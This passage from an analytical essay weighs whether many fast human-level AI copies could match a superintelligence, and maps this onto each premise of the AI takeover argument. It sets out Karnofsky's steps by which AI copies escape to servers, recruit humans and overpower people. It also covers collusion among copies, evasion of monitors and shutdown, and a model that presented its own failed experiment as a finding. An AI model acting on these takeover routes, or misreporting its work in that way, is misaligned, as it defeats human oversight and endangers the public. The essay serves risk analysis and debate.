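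With only the older methods, someone who needed to be sure of coming within 15% of the best answer might have had to check every possible division. Each extra node doubles the number of divisions. A million copies working ten times faster could check ten million times as many, enough for only 23 more nodes, while one person with the new method could handle thousands of nodes.

Quantity is a better substitute in other cases. Another participant noted that a clever clinical trial may be no more reliable than a cruder one with more patients. A large enough workforce can make up the difference when the better method saves a fixed proportion of the work. But if the saving grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as it does for the network, even a million fast copies soon fall behind unless one of them finds the better method.

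### Splitting a question into small pieces

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way for limited minds to match a much better one. In his 2016 essay *Humans Consulting HCH*, a person answering a hard question can put smaller questions to copies of the same person. Each copy can consult further copies, so none has to deal with more than a small part of the problem. If every question splits into ten, six rounds produce a million small questions, one for each member of the example population. Christiano wanted a way for people to supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to judge directly.

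The proposal works only if hard questions can be broken into easier ones. A physicist's sense of which approach looks promising comes from years of absorbing a subject, and may be impossible to reconstruct from the answers of people who each spent ten minutes on it. This objection is weaker for the example population, because each copy can spend years on its part. It would still apply to any insight that required one mind to consider more at once than a human can.

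Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested the idea with people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), participants judged short arguments for claims about film reviews, but each participant saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument. The group caught some false claims because the arguments for them depended on an implausible step. But participants disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

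In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a book and then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. The model never had to read more than a small part of a novel at a time. People who had read the books rated about 5% of the summaries as highly as an average summary by a human. Many of the others read like lists of events, which suggests that it is easy to miss how a story fits together when no reader sees all of it. But GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, so some of the failures may have had little to do with splitting up the books.

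Splitting a task among many agents works much better when someone already knows the procedure. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used a small OpenAI model on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes. The researchers gave each move to several fresh agents, which voted until one answer had a clear lead, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

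A participant in Grace's reading group who had once emulated a Turing machine by hand thought that even a massive team would struggle to do so accurately. This experiment answers that doubt by showing that voting can keep a very long computation accurate if the mistakes are mostly random. But Meyerson and colleagues also told the agents the rule for choosing each move, so while the experiment is good evidence that many weak minds can follow a long procedure, it is no evidence that they could have discovered it.

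### Kasparov versus the World

Kasparov's 1999 chess game against the World is the best-known test of one outstanding mind against a crowd. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries voted on the World's moves. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the game lasted four months. Microsoft hosted the game and appointed four young players to recommend moves, and voters could discuss the position on an online forum.

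Kasparov played White. On the tenth move, the World surprised him with a new idea in a familiar opening, which led to an unusually complicated position. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was one of the four advisers, had suggested it. She worked with people on the forum to collect their analysis in one place, and voters followed her advice for most of the game. After 50 moves, with little left on the board except queens and pawns, it was still unclear whether Kasparov could win.

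At that point, the World's organisation began to fail. On move 51, the vote went against Krush's recommendation, and someone later claimed to have cast large numbers of false votes. On move 58, her analysis did not appear in time. On the next move, most votes were for giving away the queen, and Microsoft discarded the result because of ballot stuffing. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

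Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. He was rated 2851 and Krush roughly 2400, a gap at which the weaker player would expect to score about 7%. The World therefore seems to have played far above Krush's level, and a well-organised crowd nearly closed the gap.

However, some grandmasters contributed analysis to the World's side and many participants used chess programs, so a few strong players and computers may deserve most of the credit. Kasparov had the advantage of moving first and could read the World's plans on its public forum, and the false votes may have cost the World a draw. A single game would be weak evidence even without these complications.

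The example population would have fewer problems with voting than the World team did, and every copy would start at the level of the best humans, so it would be like a crowd of Kasparovs playing someone better. The 1999 result gives some reason to think that such a crowd could compete with a moderately better player if it had enough time. But a gap as large as the one between dogs and people seems closer to Alexander's example of eight-year-olds playing a grandmaster.

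### More computation or a better model

AI researchers can test the same trade-off more directly by giving a weaker model extra computation when it answers and seeing whether it catches up with a stronger one. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with programs that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A program with a tenth of the training could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much computation during the game. Over the range Jones tested, quantity could replace quality at a fairly steady rate.

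For language models, how well extra computation substitutes for a larger model depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell and colleagues grouped competition mathematics problems by how often a small model solved them. They then compared that model, given extra computation for each answer, with a model about 14 times larger. With the same total computation, the small model often did better on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, which it almost never solved, extra computation helped very little and the larger model did better.

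In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even then, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems on the first attempt. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it reached a correct answer at least once on 57% of them. But some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and someone would still have to pick them out from thousands of wrong ones.

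The same family of models did much worse at competitive programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to work. None of the Pythia models solved any problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, while stronger models solved some of them with far fewer. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success on each problem was probably below 0.03%. That chance may not have been exactly zero, but on a realistic budget the only way to solve the problems was to use a better model. Brown and colleagues thought a lack of code in the Pythia models' training might explain the failure.

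These experiments show gaps in quality between AI models, but they don't show that such a gap exists above the best humans. Deutsch could reply that a model like Pythia is in the same position as the dog, since neither can create explanations. At most, the experiments make it less plausible that problems of this kind stop at exactly the human level.

The difference between a better mind and a better-organised group may also be less sharp than Bostrom's definitions suggest. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before answering with the output of similar models that had not been trained to reason at length. The study used 8,262 problems, and another AI labelled the passages that resembled a conversation.

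DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same base model, but DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to include a question followed by its answer. It was also 21 points more likely to include a switch to a different point of view and 19 points more likely to include an attempt to reconcile conflicting views. These comparisons control for the length of the text. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included repeated objections to its own suggestions, while DeepSeek-V3's went through the steps without self-correction and ended in a wrong answer.

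Two further experiments suggest that more conversational reasoning helps models and is not just a side effect of better training. When Kim, Lai and colleagues strengthened a feature associated with conversational surprise in a smaller model, its accuracy rose. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Self-questioning and changes of perspective began to appear in the models' reasoning, though neither was rewarded. Models that had first been trained on example dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in the reward-based training.

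Vinge similarly thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a "Society of Mind", meaning a mind made up of many interacting parts. If one model can improve by imitating a debate, a group of human-level minds might sometimes match a better mind by debating well. But developers had to retrain DeepSeek-V3 to get this improvement, and running more copies of the original model might not have produced it. Teams of agents have so far gained little on work that is hard to divide.

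### The Riemann hypothesis and ordinary work

In 2026, AI began to solve problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve. Williams (2026) describes how quickly this happened in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most prestigious in mathematics, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

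On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero. Those points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

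Such a long proof might look like a feat of speed, like the one Claude achieved in September. Claude translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years (Udinmwen, 2026, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*). Humans came up with the ideas in that proof, so a large team of competent mathematicians could have done the same work eventually.

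The Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Williams quotes, had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge recalls choosing the general direction, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and says Claude far outpaced him towards the end. One obstacle was that a known argument for a related problem counts how many times a function vanishes at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Claude suggested using a very long chain of mathematical transformations instead.

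Most of the proof's length was also unnecessary. A version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, appeared five days later and passed the checks recorded in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI can exceed the best humans at an important kind of thinking, since mathematicians had been working on the problem for 167 years. It is weaker evidence that no human could have done it. Claude knows more mathematics than any one person and can test ideas much faster, and an equally knowledgeable human with centuries to work might have found the same proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and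 has several problems. If it can be repaired, humans were capable of proving the hypothesis.

Following the proof is easier than finding it, but still not easy. Rubinstein, a mathematician, produced a 265-page guide within two days, with help from three AI systems. The guide relies on the Lean version for thirteen steps that it doesn't prove itself. The pencil-and-paper argument holds up well here, because people can check the whole proof by running a program. Understanding the proof will take longer, though Alpöge expects that mathematicians will be able to simplify it greatly.

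AI systems are much less impressive at some ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI published tests of six leading models on tasks that its staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are nearly equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and accept their first attempts.

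*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round that shows the mistakes more clearly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a cluttered chart, where a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, and Epoch AI dropped one basic charting task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

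A competent researcher would be unlikely to mistake a badly chosen setting for a discovery. More copies might catch the error if only some of them made it. But Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. Copies with that preference could produce thousands of attempts and still fail to choose the best one.

Epoch AI may not have tested the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis, but a difference between versions does not easily explain such a large contrast. Smaller contrasts appear within a single model. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. An AI can therefore be better than the best humans in one field and worse than an ordinary professional in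 another, and an average of the two is a poor measure of its ability in either.

People disagree about how far AI's mathematical ability will extend to other fields. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's results are compatible with both views. A computer can check a proof, but it takes a person with good judgement to see that a chart is cluttered or that a surprising result comes from a mistake in the set-up.

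## Which kind of superintelligence each premise of the risk argument needs

It is hard to rank an AI against the best humans if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis but misreads its own failed experiments. The risk argument doesn't need an overall ranking, because its five premises depend on different abilities. Speed or numbers may be enough for one premise and far from enough for another.

Premise 1, that people build capable AI agents, requires the least. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to AI extinction risk by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes, but it always plays to win. An agent that runs a month-long project needs similar persistence. Human project managers have it too, so a mind under the per-mind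 ceiling is enough for this premise. Greater speed and numbers mainly make such agents more profitable.

Premise 2, that some agents have aims that conflict with ours, doesn't require superhuman ability either. Training rewards behaviour, and a system may learn an aim that only happened to accompany the rewarded behaviour. MIRI compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to nutritious food and now leads people to junk food. Hiding a conflicting aim isn't especially difficult, since even fairly unintelligent people can act nice until they have a chance to seize power.

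Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that organisations adopt technology in stages, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help developers work on. MIRI answers that a test is like a board game played under observation, which reveals little about what the player would do with real power.

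Quality superintelligence makes these tests harder because people can't reliably reward good solutions they don't understand. People can in principle check the work of a mind no better than the best experts, but a large population of such minds would produce a lot of work to check. If checking took only 1% as long as doing the work, the example population would need 440,000 full-time expert inspectors.

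Making more copies of a model does not make dangerous aims more likely. Suppose that each separately trained model has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims. With a million copies of one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are dangerous and a 90% chance that none are. With ten independently trained models, the chance that at least one is dangerous rises to about 65%, but the chance that all ten are is one in ten billion. Systems copied from a single model are therefore far more likely to all be dangerous at once than systems trained independently, which matters a great deal for premise 4.

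### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Premise 3, that hostile agents could overpower humanity if they acted together, is where the capped and superintelligence versions differ most. Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes leaves aside why AIs might turn on people and asks what would happen if they did. His argument has five steps:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second.
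2. The developer uses the same amount of computation to run copies. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so 300 million copies could each work for a year.
3. The copies earn money, which pays for more hardware, and they find ways to run on less of it. Their population could quickly reach billions.
4. Some of them obtain servers that people can't easily switch off. They might recruit human allies to rent the servers, or take over a company's machines while appearing to do their normal work.
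5. From this headquarters, they develop weapons, build robots or break into other computers until they can overpower everyone else.

Three hundred million copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the US armed forces, reserves included. Karnofsky thinks a hostile population with human-like skills and numbers comparable to humanity's would already threaten civilisation. He asks readers who doubt that AIs without bodies could do much to imagine an equally large population of skilled humans on another planet attacking us through the internet.

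The figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and are for an AI that arrives around 2036. At 2021 prices, 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. The number of copies that could run for a year depends only on the ratio of the computation used in training to the computation needed to run each copy, so an AI that needed ten times as much computation to run would allow 30 million copies. If training took four months, the same machines could run about 950 million copies of the original AI at once.

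Current estimates are lower than Karnofsky's figure but no longer far from it. Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI in October 2025 is 7 million digital workers, about a fortieth of his figure, though the top of its range roughly matches his. The industry-wide estimate of 33 to 171 million instances of the best models is closer than the central estimate for OpenAI. These instances can't yet do everything a remote worker can, so the assumption about the population's size now looks less speculative than the assumption about its skills.

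Karnofsky's 300 million copies, running day and night, would do about 1.3 billion work-years a year, 30 times the example population's 44 million. Those 44 million work-years are less than 1% of what the world's five billion working-age people could do, although the copies' work would be of far higher quality than average. The example population would need about seven doublings to match the quantity of work humanity could do. If the computing cost of AI work kept falling fourfold a year, this would take about three and a half years with no increase in spending. Step 3 therefore matters more for the example population than for Karnofsky's, which starts much closer to that quantity.

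The largest assumption comes before step 1, where Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that humans consistently build AIs that coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Email would let them communicate, but it would not give them a reason to want the same thing. The essay supports premise 3 but assumes premise 4.

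Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single AI that escaped would find plenty of computing power and little competition for it. It could copy itself onto a few servers, recruit some people and earn money to rent more servers, all while looking like an ordinary trading business. The AI could then increase its own numbers, so keeping the initial population small would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

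### From labour to power

Having more skilled labour might not give an AI developer power. Testing and manufacture would delay most physical products, and hundreds of millions of new workers would be hard to organise. The developer might not have long to solve these problems, because rivals could build similar AI within a year or two.

Software, financial trading and hacking avoid the delays because they require no factory. A company with valuable designs can borrow against them before it makes anything, and AIs could manage other AIs. Karnofsky's scenario doesn't depend on quick success in every industry, since the copies only need enough money to get more hardware.

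Rivalry between states would make an AI takeover less predictable without clearly making it less likely. A government that saw a rival about to deploy millions of expert AIs might sabotage the project or attack its data centres. But the same fear could lead governments to put their own AIs in protected sites with independent power supplies and set them to work on weapons. If those AIs were hostile, they would already have the headquarters that step 4 requires, and they might be able to take over with far fewer than hundreds of millions of copies.

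Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power to change their environment, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, and want to stop them from turning into power. A company could give each AI access only to the systems its job requires, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs. This approach doesn't depend on whether the capabilities come from speed, numbers or quality.

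MIRI responds that an AI buried underground with no network connection might be harmless, but that nobody would pay for one, because people build AI to affect the world and so give it the access it needs. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, adds that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools for predicting illness, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions.

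Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. This is a significant gap for premise 3. A million copies with no access to weapons, factories or human allies could do great economic damage through computers, but it is less clear that they could outfight anyone. If they controlled drones and military networks, they would start from a much stronger position.

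### How much "That Alien Message" owes to clever minds

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the best-known illustration of what speed could do against a more powerful opponent. In the story, the average IQ is 140 by our standards, and a potential Einstein appears once in a thousand people instead of once in a million. One day the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes images from another universe, where aliens are apparently running the humans' universe as a computer simulation. The images arrive ten years apart, and people use the time between them to work out much of the physics of the aliens' universe.

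Over the following ages, the humans learn to communicate with the aliens, conclude that the aliens are not very bright, and persuade them to grant access to their internet. The humans then work out how alien proteins fold and trick an alien into mixing the contents of vials that arrive by post. The mixture builds tiny machines that finally let the humans act at a reasonable speed. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

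The humans therefore think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens. The number of humans matters much less, since most of them are frozen while nine cloned supergeniuses run the Earth. Over half a billion years, a crew of nine would live a combined total of about 4.5 billion years. Each copy in the example population would do only 30 days of thinking in three days, and all the copies together would do about 82,000 years' worth.

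Much of the half a billion years is spent waiting, though, and the important thinking takes far less time. The humans solve protein folding in about a century, or roughly 900 years of work for a crew of nine. If that work could be divided perfectly, the example population could do it in under an hour. But if each step depended on the last, a copy running at ten times human speed would take a decade. We can't tell from the story how much of the work is serial, so we can't use it to decide whether a million moderately fast minds could replace a few extremely fast ones.

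The story also gives the humans an advantage in quality. The aliens' Einsteins may be no better than human undergraduates, and the narrator says the aliens are easy to persuade because they are not bright. The humans win because they are both smarter and faster. Under the per-mind ceiling, an AI's opponents would include people just as clever as any of its copies, some of them working in computer security. A 60-billion-fold speed advantage might well defeat them anyway, since they would have three days to think while the AI had half a billion years. With only a tenfold advantage, its opponents' intelligence would matter a great deal.

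Yudkowsky's moral is that a mind can learn a lot from very little evidence. He thinks a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The people in the story reach similar insights by spending ten years on each image, so quantity of thought takes the place of quality. But this substitution works because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. Even in the story, although more thought produces better theories, the humans still need new observations to choose between them. Two theories survive ten years of study of the first image, the second image favours one of them, and the third forces a major revision.

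### What better minds would add

MIRI firmly favours the version of the risk argument that relies on superintelligence. It expects AI to pass human ability quickly, as in Go, where programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. It compares a conflict with superintelligence to playing chess against Stockfish, except that the real world offers far more possible moves. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively. The essay's forecast that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence closely matches the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both reviewed the essay.

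But MIRI's explanation of how the AI would win relies surprisingly little on better minds. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would make about two hundred years of scientific progress every week and defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat a medieval one. This minimum fits under the per-mind ceiling, though MIRI adds that a real superintelligence would also have better thoughts and better ways to share information.

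This nation differs from the example population mostly in speed. A thousand years of thinking takes 37 days at 10,000 times human speed and a century at ten times.

MIRI acknowledges that the nation's scientists would often have to wait for tests. If even 1% of research time were unavoidable waiting, two centuries of progress would take at least two years. To finish in about two weeks, the scientists would have to cut that share to about 0.01%.

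MIRI thinks superintelligences could greatly shorten the time that experiments take. Google's software developers can test several designs a day, whereas the engineers of a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. A very fast mind could plan and simulate every project that carefully. It could also work with microorganisms or tiny machines, which allow quicker experiments than large ones. Quality might matter most here, since a mind with better judgement needs fewer experiments.

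### Plans people cannot foresee

Proponents of the superintelligence version often argue that people can't defend themselves against plans they can't imagine. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an AI "cognitively uncontainable" in some area if people can't effectively imagine or search through its options. In the strong form, people might not recognise that a plan would work even if they saw it in advance.

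In *Strong uncontainability*, Yudkowsky describes a person from the 10th century who wants to know how someone in the 20th might cool a house. The person might think of diverting a stream through the living room. A drawing of an air conditioner would not help, because air conditioners work by relations between pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew about in the 10th century.

This example is about knowledge, though it is usually used to argue for quality superintelligence. As the article points out, people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. The later people also had a thousand years of discoveries made by ordinary human minds. A large enough population of human-level AIs could in principle create a similar gap.

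The example population would do so slowly if it spread its effort across all of science. It would supply about five times the world's research labour, so even if progress rose in proportion to labour, a thousand years' worth would take two centuries. In a narrow field, the gap could open much sooner. If the whole population worked on a subject with 10,000 full-time researchers worldwide, it would do as much work in one year as those researchers would in 4,400. Diminishing returns and slow experiments would waste much of this effort, but the copies could still find methods of attack that no defender had thought of.

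An AI doesn't have to be better than people to surprise them. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a less competent system may search among possibilities that humans rarely consider, and that this accounts for many stories about programs doing unexpected things. People can't predict every move of a superior chess program, because if they could, they could play as well as it does, but a program they can't predict may still play badly.

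Some tasks are also impossible for any mind. Nobody can beat a competent player at noughts and crosses within the rules, and *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which we understand chemistry well enough to rule out. Human psychology and computer security leave much more room for surprises. A quality superintelligence would probably find options there that people could not foresee, while a population of human-level minds might find them where it could concentrate its effort.

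Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests, two skills that matter for a takeover. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and they think humans are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is unavoidable but sees no reason for the limit to lie exactly at human level. Human forecasting has improved since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters and later through better ways of combining their predictions. Those gains came from selecting and organising human minds, which suggests that a collective could improve further even with a ceiling on the ability of each mind.

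### Whether the copies would act together

AIs gain little advantage over humanity from their numbers if they work against one another. Premise 4 requires them to share an aim, or at least to prefer allying with each other to allying with people. Identical training makes this easier but does not guarantee it. If each of a million copies wants a high score on its own task, they want a million different things, and two of them may compete for the same computer.

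In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that developers can make it difficult for even superintelligent systems to collude. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion is fragile when many different systems have conflicting tasks, limited contact and little shared knowledge of the situation, and when a single defector can ruin the plot.

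Drexler recommends dividing important work between people and separate AI systems. Several AIs would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose between the plans. Specialised agents would then carry out one step at a time while separate systems monitor the results. Developers already have reasons to organise work this way, because independent critics also catch ordinary mistakes.

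By these criteria, the example population is a mixed case. Suppose each of the million copies has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of revealing a plot. The chance that they all keep quiet is then about one in 22,000. But copies of one model may not decide independently. If the model never reports its fellow conspirators, none of the million copies will. Bad behaviour can also spread, as it did among the agents in Vaid's experiments.

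A common reply to Drexler is that cleverer systems would get around the arrangement. If twenty superintelligent AIs could all do better by cooperating, it seems rash to assume that people could trick them into betraying one another. They might predict each other's choices well enough to cooperate without communicating. This reply depends heavily on the quality of their intelligence, because human-level minds are not usually that good at predicting strangers. But a copy can predict another copy by considering what it would do in the same position, so similarity could give the example population some of the coordination that others expect from superintelligence.

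Developers can weaken this advantage by restricting what copies send to one another, withholding a shared clock so that simultaneous action is harder, or rerunning a copy from a saved state and comparing its behaviour. They can also use different models for different jobs, but commercial incentives often favour training one general model and selling millions of copies, which is cheaper.

People would also have AI on their side. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to favour defenders, who can search their own software for weaknesses and repair them before an attacker finds them. Under the per-mind ceiling, this is a strong reply to premise 3. Nine million loyal copies would outnumber one million hostile ones and be no worse in quality. A single mind far better than any defender might still beat them, so loyal human-level AIs offer less protection against quality superintelligence.

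Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies or countries would not help if their AIs sided with one another. This is true, but it makes the capped version rely even more on premise 4. A successful conspiracy would have to include or neutralise most of the AIs that people were counting on for defence. One fault might be enough to make them all join if they were copies of the same model. But if several developers had trained them differently, the conspirators would need a reason to trust systems with other aims. AIs with different aims might prefer dividing the world among themselves to leaving people in charge, or some might get a better deal by helping people defeat the rest.

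### Acting before people can respond

Premise 5, that people would not stop the AIs in time, seems to depend mainly on speed, though thinking faster does not speed up physical work such as building a factory or transporting weapons. If a company needs two days to confirm an attack and shut down its servers, each copy in the example population has 20 days to think, which is plenty of time to change tactics, move to other computers or find an excuse that delays the decision.

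Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most human activities don't require superhuman reaction times. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the rest. A bank or power company could use a similar system to cut off an AI's access as soon as it behaved suspiciously. This would remove much of the advantage of thinking ten times faster, provided the monitor recognised the attack and was not part of it.

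More AIs can try more plans. MIRI observes that a superintelligence could pursue many routes to takeover at once and would need only one to work. But unlike a failed attempt at a proof, a failed attack can give the attacker away. Suppose that each plan has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of leading people to discover it and shut the AIs down. If the AIs try one plan after another, their overall chance of success never rises above about 9%, however many plans they have.

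If a hundred independent plans each had a 1% chance of success and were launched at the same moment, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 63%. But the AIs would have to prepare all of them first, and if each preparation carried a separate 10% risk of discovery, the chance of keeping all hundred secret would be about one in 38,000. The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and people might not act on a real discovery. The example illustrates why secrecy and better plans can matter more than the number of attempts.

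Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people can quickly go from obedience to open fighting once they see others will join them. AIs could similarly behave well for years while companies gave them more work and more access. People might then find it hard to switch the AIs off without damaging the economy, even if they no longer trusted them. MIRI raises the same problem and adds that one company's decision to stop would not prevent less cautious companies from continuing.

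The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens to explain why ordinary safeguards would fail against a superintelligence. In the joke, a good password protects people from common criminals, but nothing protects them from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The Mossad consists entirely of human minds, and its advantages are resources, training and organisation, which a population under the per-mind ceiling could also have. However, states do manage to resist one another's intelligence services, often because they have capable services of their own.

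The AI Futures Project thinks that monitoring and other controls are valuable while AI remains close to human level, but it doubts that AI will stay there. Its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor over premise 5 is therefore partly about quality, because the better an AI's mind is, the less people can rely on it to miss weaknesses in their controls.

The table applies these arguments to each premise, using the example population for speed and numbers.

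| Premise | Speed | Numbers | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People build capable agents | Unnecessary, but makes agents more profitable | Unnecessary, but makes agents more profitable | Unnecessary |
| 2. Some have conflicting aims | Unnecessary, but leaves less time for checking | Unnecessary, but all copies share the same fault | Unnecessary, but makes their work harder to judge |
| 3. They could outproduce humanity | Helps, except where work involves waiting | Probably enough if the population can keep doubling | Could reduce the labour and experiments needed |
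| 3. They could outfight humanity | Helps most with hacking and controlling machines | Perhaps enough with access to weapons or human allies | Makes victory more likely, through better weapons and strategy |
| 3. They could make plans people cannot foresee | Not enough at ten times human speed | Plausible in a narrow field | Very likely in complex areas such as psychology |
| 4. They would act together | Little effect | Similar copies may coordinate easily, but more members can mean more leaks | Could defeat attempts to keep them apart |
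| 5. People would not stop them in time | Helps where software can act alone | Allows more attempts, with more chances of discovery | Helps most with secrecy and choosing a plan that works |

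## What a limit on AI intelligence would have to cover

People who want to keep AI "no smarter than the best humans" could mean any of three limits. A per-mind ceiling restricts only how well each instance thinks. A ceiling on quality and speed also stops any instance from thinking faster than a person. A whole-system ceiling restricts what all the instances can achieve together.

A limit on the intelligence of each AI would allow the example population, and even one a thousand times larger or faster. Most of what makes the superintelligence argument worrying would therefore remain. The AIs would still have far more expert labour than any human organisation and extra time to think in a crisis. But they could not make plans that no human could devise, and people could defend themselves with loyal AIs that think just as well.

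*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that this loss may not matter much. Strong superiority on only one or two dimensions might give an AI a decisive advantage, it says, since human groups have often exploited fairly small leads in science, technology or planning. But the groups that lost usually couldn't quickly acquire what the winners had, whereas people facing the example population might already have similar AIs of their own.

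### Limiting speed as well as quality

Suppose a rule also held each copy to human speed. A million copies running day and night would then do 4.4 million work-years a year instead of 44 million. Their owner could restore the total by running ten million copies, which at Hanson's prices would need no extra hardware, so the limit would have little effect on work that divides well. With λ between 0.4 and 0.7, the ten million slower copies would make between a quarter and half as much research progress as the example population.

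The loss is much greater for serial work. A chain of reasoning that takes an expert ten years would take one of these copies more than two years, compared with twelve weeks at ten times human speed. If a company needed two days to confirm an attack and shut down its servers, each copy would have two days to think, the same as the defenders. The copies would not need sleep, but a security team can work in shifts. Proponents of the capped version could hardly argue that AIs would act before people could respond, and would have to rely on the AIs' numbers and coordination instead.

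A regulator would also have to decide what counts as human speed. Current models write far faster than people read, but on some problems they take longer than an expert who sees the answer immediately.

### Limiting the whole system

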